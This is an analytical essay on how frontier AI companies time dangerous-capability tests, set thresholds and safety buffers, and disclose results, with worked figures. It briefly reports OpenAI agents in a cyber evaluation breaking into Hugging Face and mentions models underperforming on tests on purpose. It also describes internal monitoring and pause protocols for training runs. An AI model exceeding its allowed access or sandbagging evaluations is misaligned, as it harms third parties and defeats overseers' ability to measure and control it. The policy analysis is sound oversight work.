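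OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra soon after, in September. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". No model had finished the older, weakly defended network until April.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. The models worked without human help, and their cyber safeguards, which are active in the public versions, were disabled. The task was easier because nobody defended the network during the attack and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence that the models can break into a hardened network that nobody is monitoring,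 but weaker evidence that they can break into one with an alert security team.

With 95 per cent confidence, twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply a success rate above about 78 per cent on this network, but they give no upper limit on the model's ability. Zero Energy was too hard for one model and too easy for the next, and none of the three produced a result in between.

Tests with several levels of difficulty lose less information. The security firm Irregular compared the same two generations on tasks that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates were:

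| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Here the older model already shows some dangerous ability, the newer one shows much more, and the top level leaves room for later models. The difficulty labels are imperfect, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, but a trigger set at a 10 per cent success rate on hard tasks would have fired for that model, a generation before Zero Energy was beaten. Partial credit also gives earlier warning. On the older AISI network, Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but would have scored zero under pass-or-fail scoring.

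### Ruling out a danger and showing that it is present

Zero Energy is a test for showing that a danger is present, and it is so demanding that a model that passes clearly has a serious ability. A model that fails may still be dangerous on an easier target. Ruling a danger out requires an easier test that any dangerous model should pass. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide someone through making a weapon. Passing such a test is only weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models could pass it too.

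Testers can sort results that have a margin of error in the same way. Let the interval for a model's ability run from L to U, and let the threshold be T. If U is below T, testers have ruled the capability out. If L is above T, they have shown that the model has it. Otherwise the question is open. With Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, a threshold of 60 hours would be ruled out, one of 8 hours would be crossed, and one of 40 hours would be undecided. If the interval stayed this wide as models improved, and ability doubled every four months, a trigger that fires when testers can no longer rule the capability out would fire about 11 months before one that requires proof.

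A policy therefore has to specify a default outcome for when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic did so in October 2024. According to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The change put the burden of proof on those who wanted weaker safeguards, but it also removed the fixed pass marks that outsiders could have used to check the decision.

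Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In one trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but released it with the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, which added filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

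Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the 2024 study of password-locked models, welcomed the safeguards but objected that a company should not quietly lower a requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic said that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That may be right, but the timing shows a weakness of precautionary triggers. A company that decides both when to apply a safeguard and what the safeguard includes can apply it early and still weaken it.

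In February 2026, Anthropic made the opposite decision on unclear evidence, concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability, and on the test of speeding up code it scored well above the mark for 40 hours of human work. Because those tests could no longer rule the ability out, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees. By the final count, none of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

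The people surveyed use the models every day, and they see failures of judgement that automated tests miss. METR's later results on open-ended tasks suggest that such failures are real. But only 16 people answered, they work for the company that wants to release the model, and some lowered their estimates after Anthropic discussed the question with them. Anthropic may have been correcting a misunderstanding, but an outsider can't tell whether it was doing that or applying pressure. Saturated tests led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4, but with Opus 4.6 they led it to look for other evidence, which favoured release.

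### A threshold that is hard to read even in principle

Better tests might have settled whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level job. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is harder to test because it depends on the pace of progress across the whole company. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

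Anthropic would recognise a dramatic acceleration if the rate of progress in overall capability doubled. The new rate must be twice what the company would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

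Doubling the rate of progress doubles the exponent in the growth of effective compute. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times better algorithms, for a 9x increase in effective compute. Twice the rate means fitting two such years into one, or 9 × 9 = 81x. If r is the new rate relative to the old, effective compute grows by 9ʳ in a year, so a small error in r causes a large error in estimated growth. An r of 1.3 gives 17x, and an r of 3 gives 729x.

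*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate that METR gave for Anthropic after its investigation in October 2026. The central estimate was roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times that rate. The threshold of 2 is near the middle of the interval, so the measurement neither rules out the acceleration nor shows that it is present.

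Readers of the same report disagreed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user found that METR's public data also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On Anthropic's example, that is 36x a year, well short of 81x. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published curve without the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

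The question of cause is harder still, since it requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI. The July revision addressed one case, in which progress is steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the two effects might continue to cancel out. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means AI could do a very large share of the research without crossing this part of the threshold, leaving only the test of full replacement to catch it. Anthropic had already revised the definition in April, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

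Even a perfect measurement might come late. Because researchers' work is only one input to progress, alongside computing power for training and experiments, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires making researchers four to nine times as productive at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, as the easier ideas run out. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. Her estimate depends on a very simple economic model, and she calls it very uncertain. If it is roughly right, reviewers who watch for doubled progress will see it only after AI has transformed the work inside the company. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties attached, may be sensible.

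### Acting before the evidence is clear

When testers can't rule out that a model has a capability, the company usually takes the precaution of acting as if it does, as with Opus 4. OpenAI did the same before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its policy defines a Critical level of cyber capability, at which a model can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The model did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule this level out, so it increased its testing of safeguards and strengthened security while it continued to evaluate the model.

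That precaution looks right in hindsight, because AISI thinks its Zero Energy result supports the Critical rating. If OpenAI had waited for such a test, it would have had no proof until December. But AISI disabled the safeguards for its test, so the result doesn't show how well they work.

The case for precaution depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the model has the capability. Acting is the better choice when

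p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability exceeds 10 per cent. A trigger set that low will produce many false alarms, but while models keep improving, many of them will just be early. A company that adds filters six months too soon pays for six extra months of filtering and blocks some legitimate scientists, but it would have needed the filters anyway.

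This argument weakens as tests saturate. Once every new model passes the rule-out tests, a precautionary trigger stays on permanently and gives no further information. The company then needs a harder test for the next threshold, and if it doesn't have one, it faces the same choice again with more expensive safeguards. For automated research, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include protection against theft by the most capable states and against a company's own chief executive. No company can put these protections in place in the week a test becomes inconclusive, and Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting such recommendations alone while its competitors carry on. F is much larger here than for a filter on biology questions, so a company has a strong reason to demand more evidence in the area where its tests provide the least.

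## Evaluation schedules, delays and safety buffers

A company that wants stronger evidence before it adopts expensive safeguards needs time to gather it. The time available depends on when the company tests, how long the tests and the decision take, and how far below the capability threshold its trigger is set. Since 2023 the leading companies have rewritten their testing rules, mostly by removing fixed numbers. Some of the delays can be dated from events in 2026.

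### Anthropic's schedule since 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) required testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required testing every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic saw a risk that a single training run could take a model well past a threshold, because developers train models in discrete sizes. Serious tests are also slow, because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give warning somewhat before real danger, and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute. Because the buffer was larger than the 4x interval between tests, a model that narrowly missed the warning level at one test should still be below the real threshold at the next, and training could continue while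 the testers worked.

The tests also had to allow for later improvements. A model counted as dangerous if it already had a listed ability, or if it could gain one through further post-training using less than 1 per cent of its total training compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be 10²⁴ FLOP.

If a warning sign appeared before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

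In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the calendar interval to six months and dropped both the 6x buffer and the 1 per cent budget. It explained that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. If physical compute grows 3x a year and algorithmic progress contributes another 6x, effective compute grows 18x a year and roughly doubles in the extra three months. The longer interval is then worthwhile if better tests reveal capabilities equivalent to more than a doubling of effective compute. Better prompts and tools have often produced larger gains than that.

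Anthropic dropped the 1 per cent budget because new research can make a specific method outdated. For example, the reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models would have roughly fitted the 2023 budget, but only testers who knew the method could have used it. In its new policy, Anthropic instead asked testers to match the effort of a likely adversary.

Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure such as the 6x buffer. Showing that a test triggers at one sixth of the effective compute needed for a dangerous model requires knowing how much that is, and nobody had a dangerous model to calibrate against. The buffer was therefore weaker protection than it looked. Without it, however, outsiders could not hold the company to a minimum margin, only to a requirement that each model be "sufficiently far" from the thresholds.

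Under the version in force from May 2025, Anthropic first assessed each model quickly, then tested it fully if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. That phrase meant a 4x gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it could not measure their effect. It aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

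That version also contained two smaller buffers. If a model was just under a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could allow it less than the usual 4x of further training until the next safeguards were ready. Anthropic also watched for an earlier ability, completing a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, before it tested for automated research. People could disagree about when a model has reached this checkpoint, because going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or about eight months at one doubling every four months.

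The February 2026 rewrite replaced this procedure with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and with off-cycle updates for certain new models. The policy no longer has an effective-compute trigger. Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

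Other reasons had little to do with measurement. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic doubted it could meet the most demanding safeguards alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says the first policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards. Publishing a report every few months is a much lighter duty, but it requires Anthropic to state its best judgement publicly while the slow studies continue, which a trigger that depends on a clear result would not do.

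### Rules based on releases

OpenAI's first framework took effect on 18 December 2023 and limited a model's development or deployment based on its level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies. The framework called for tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough and at every doubling of effective compute, a shorter interval than Anthropic's.

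Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a model when it plans to deploy it, not at fixed intervals of compute or time. The rule covers every frontier model meant for the public, agents that are a substantial advance even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, OpenAI also picks a point during development at which to test it.

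Because the rule applies to the finished system, it can catch gains from reinforcement learning or new tools. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether an internal agent represents a "substantial increase" before the full tests have shown how capable it is. In unclear cases, a group of OpenAI's own leaders decides.

One of the framework's thresholds could be reached very late. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as Critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate before the second condition is met. OpenAI labels this condition a lagging indicator.

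OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does use legal compute thresholds. A model can therefore fall under one of the company's frameworks and not the other.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision replaced those intervals with alert thresholds, meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lets providers define their own trigger points for lighter tests, for example by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. This flexibility suits companies with different methods, but two providers can follow the code and still test at very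 different times.

### From a finished model to an informed public

The delays begin before any formal test, because a company's staff may start using a model as soon as it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

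Testing can itself be dangerous. The same month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A schedule that requires tests only before public release does not protect against such incidents.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how long a review takes when a company treats it as urgent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. By the time of publication, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September, 25 days after the first determination, that further tests had confirmed the Critical rating. AISI published its Zero Energy result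 in December, almost four months after the first determination.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, the current version, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so staff could use a model for months before the 30 days begin. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model to the public, it publishes the analysis at release.

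A second 30-day rule concerns the regular Risk Reports, each of which describes Anthropic's models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be thorough without needing last-minute changes. Suppose it releases a model the day after a report's cutoff date and judges that the model is not significantly more capable than earlier ones. If the next report comes six months after the current one, readers may wait seven months for a Risk Report that covers the model. They will usually have a system card in the meantime, but Anthropic aims for a higher standard in its Risk Reports.

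When a full external review is due, Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and asks them for public comments within 30 days, so the comments may be due as late as 37 days after the board receives the report. The review is required only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can also ask for one.

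The longest documented delay of 2026 concerned the pace of progress. METR later dated the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining to February, but the public learned of it only on 22 November. Part of this delay was unavoidable, because nobody can recognise a new trend from one model. But if recognising the trend takes two or three months, as in Ho and colleagues' simulations, most of the nine months was probably a delay in disclosure. The safety findings OpenAI publishes with each frontier release cover dangerous capabilities and need not include a change in the pace of pretraining.

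The table shows how much effective compute would grow during each of these delays at 18x a year.

| Delay | Length | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first determination about Astra to confirmed rating | 25 days | 1.2× |
| Anthropic's target for testing and deciding, 2025 | About a month | 1.3× |
| Anthropic's report to its board until outside comments | Up to 37 days | 1.3× |
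| First determination about Astra until AISI's published result | Almost 4 months | 2.5× |
| Anthropic's longest interval between full tests, 2024 to 2026 | 6 months | 4.2× |
| OpenAI's faster pretraining until disclosure | About 9 months | 8.7× |

The tests and the decision take up little of this time. Waiting for the next scheduled test, or for a company to tell anyone, takes much longer, so testing and disclosing sooner would help more than making the tests faster.

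### How long a safety buffer lasts

If effective compute grows 18x a year, Anthropic's original 6x buffer would last

12 × ln 6 / ln 18 = 7.4 months

In the worst case, waiting for the next test uses up most of the sixfold safety buffer. A model falls just short of the warning level, and the company doesn't test again until effective compute has grown another fourfold, which takes 5.8 months at 18x a year. The model is then a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the threshold, and growth at the same rate closes that gap in 1.7 months. After a month for testing and a decision, only about three weeks remain for work on safeguards.

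Weak elicitation can remove the margin. Suppose the testers miss abilities equivalent to a factor of 3 in effective compute. The real buffer is then 6/3, or 2, which lasts 2.9 months. That is shorter than a three-month review and only half the 5.8 months between tests, so the model could cross the threshold almost three months before the next test while the company still had it recorded as safely below.

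The next table reverses the calculation and shows the buffer a company would need at 18x a year if testing and deciding take one month and new safeguards take another three.

| Time between tests | Total time to cover | Buffer needed | Buffer needed if tests miss a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 11× | 33× |
| 3 months | 7 months | 5.4× | 16× |
| 1 month | 5 months | 3.3× | 10× |

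Under these assumptions, the 2023 policy's three-month tests and 6x buffer would have been just adequate if the tests had brought out the model's full ability. The six-month cycle needs about twice that buffer. Anthropic dropped the buffer figure when it lengthened the cycle, so readers could no longer tell from the policy how much the buffer had to grow.

The three-month figure is a guess, and the safeguards matter more than anything else in the table. A company that already runs good filters on biology questions could extend them to a new model in days, but defences against theft by a state may take years. At growth of 18x a year, no practical buffer covers several years of work, since even two years would require a buffer of 324x. The company would have to start building such safeguards long before any model came near a warning level.

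The pace of progress could also change. If it doubled, the 6x buffer would last 3.7 months, or 1.4 months if a factor of 3 were hidden. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023, when it suggested that higher levels of danger might require tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer. By 2026 it had removed the numbers for both the testing interval and the buffer from its policy.

### Combining triggers

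Every quantity examined so far misses something, so a policy can use several and start a review when any of them reaches its threshold. A fairly complete rule would start a review when effective compute has grown by a set factor, a capability index has risen by a set number of points, a model has passed a specific dangerous-capability test, or a set number of months has gone by.

Suppose one trigger misses 30 per cent of threshold crossings and another misses 40 per cent. If their errors are independent, a rule that calls for a review when either trigger fires misses 12 per cent of crossings (0.3 × 0.4). If the second trigger misses every crossing that the first misses, the rule misses 30 per cent, the same as the first trigger alone.

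| Rule | Crossings missed if errors are independent | Crossings missed if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Review when either trigger fires | 12% | 30% |
| Review only when both fire | 58% | 40% |

Two triggers that measure similar things are likely to be wrong at the same time. For example, raw compute and pretraining loss would both have missed the jump from GPT-4o to o1. An index complements compute better because it covers post-training.

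False alarms add up in the same way. If one trigger fires for 10 per cent of harmless models and another for 20 per cent, a rule that responds to either one fires for 28 per cent if the triggers are independent, and for a maximum of 30 per cent if their false alarms never overlap. Requiring both to fire would reduce this to 2 per cent in the independent case, but would miss more than half of the real crossings. A policy could therefore require a week of automated tests when any trigger fires, and stronger evidence before halting a training run.

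A date is the crudest of the four conditions, but it is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on an estimate. A company that assumes algorithmic progress of 3x a year when the true rate is 6x would let effective compute grow sixfold between tests instead of fourfold. A rule that also requires a test every six months limits the growth to 4.2x, and a three-month rule limits it to 2.1x. But the backup fails if the scheduled test is poor, and Anthropic found that frequent tests tended to be worse.

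In 2025, Anthropic used a combined rule in which effective compute, the calendar or the responsible officer's judgement could trigger a review. The officer can respond to surprises that no formula anticipates, such as the June 2024 Sonnet's large jump in coding ability. But this discretion depends on one employee's willingness to delay colleagues, so it is safer as an addition to measured triggers than as a replacement for them.

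### Forecasting

A company can also gain time by predicting a model's abilities before training it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to write these forecasts before each training run and to include the chance that the model would reach the next level of danger, though only to inform executives and the board. The 2025 version of its policy required informal forecasts after each full test of how much further training and better elicitation might raise the results before the next test.

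Suppose reviewers think a capability threshold lies at 166 on Epoch AI's index, and a company's best model scores 158, give or take three points. If scores rise by 15 points a year, the company should reach the threshold in about six months. Measurement error alone means it could take anywhere from four to nine months, and if progress becomes twice as fast, it could take as little as two. The threshold itself could also be wrong, because nobody has shown that a given index score corresponds to a given danger.

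Forecasts of specific skills are even weaker. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not indicate that the next generation would solve it. The Frontier Model Forum considers it difficult to predict a model's final abilities even from early snapshots of it.

Forecasts could be more useful as a trigger for review. If a company records its prediction before training and the model does much better, the company has misjudged its own progress, which is a good reason for a review even if the model is below every threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar when results depart sharply from the pattern of earlier generations. It adds that an unexpectedly low score may deserve a closer look, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

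### Testing during training and use

Developers can shorten the wait for the next test by running lightweight tests continuously. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers track loss on scientific text and benchmark scores throughout training, and a few have begun to build dashboards that would show a jump as it happens. Anthropic had a simple version of this in 2025. If a model required the stronger security standard before that standard was in place, the company would compare later models with that model during pretraining and pause when one became equally capable.

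The main difficulty is that tests of an unfinished model are unreliable. Before fine-tuning, the model may not follow instructions well enough for a benchmark to be informative, and its scores may not rise smoothly with compute. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to fine-tune and test snapshots from the middle of large training runs, and relied on the safety buffer to cover the remaining error. This works for early warning, but a low score from a partly trained model is weak evidence that the finished model will lack the tested capability.

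Continuous tests also have to be automatic, and models saturate automatic tests first. OpenAI therefore uses two tiers. It runs automated tests, with pass marks set in advance, on every covered model, and its safety group can order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts, if it needs more evidence. OpenAI adopted the two tiers because advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, with less training for each. A laboratory study may still finish after the next model is out, which is the problem Anthropic ran into. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running the most expensive studies periodically, instead of for each release, to measure the danger from AI in general.

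Monitoring a model's behaviour can catch what the tests miss. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, but not every use of models with tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

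An hour is much shorter than the weeks or months in a test schedule. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers, which is a substantial burden but probably a small one compared with pausing a large run. However, it responds to what a model does, so it gives no warning of a skill the model has not yet used, and it would not protect anyone from a stolen copy. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal stage. This brings part of the review forward to when staff start using a model.

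### Earlier access for outsiders

External reviews add delay because they usually start after the company has finished its own evaluation. If Anthropic tests a model for a month, sends its report to the board and only then involves external reviewers, their comments may arrive 67 days after testing began. Effective compute could have grown by a factor of 1.7 by then. Giving reviewers the model at the start would let most of their work overlap with the company's. Anthropic hopes to have external reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may require this later.

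Companies may hesitate to give outside testers early access because an unreleased model is a valuable secret, each extra tester is another possible route for theft, and early versions may behave differently from the one people eventually use. Anthropic's rules already address some of these concerns by requiring reviewers to keep confidential information private while otherwise letting them publish their concerns. Early access would be most useful for models that a company uses only internally, because no release date prompts an outside test.

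Regular disclosure of inputs would need less access to the models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much goes to capabilities research, serving customers and other work. An outside auditor would check the figures. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same disclosures could reveal within weeks that a company had moved a large share of its chips into training stronger models. At 18x a year, effective compute would grow only 12 per cent between two-weekly reports.

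A company could manipulate the figures by labelling capabilities research as something else, or by doing it on computers that the audit does not cover. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand strong pressure to cheat, and estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Even an exact account of compute would not show that a company had found a better algorithm. A regulator would also need regular measurements of loss or capability on unreleased models to notice a change like OpenAI's in February.
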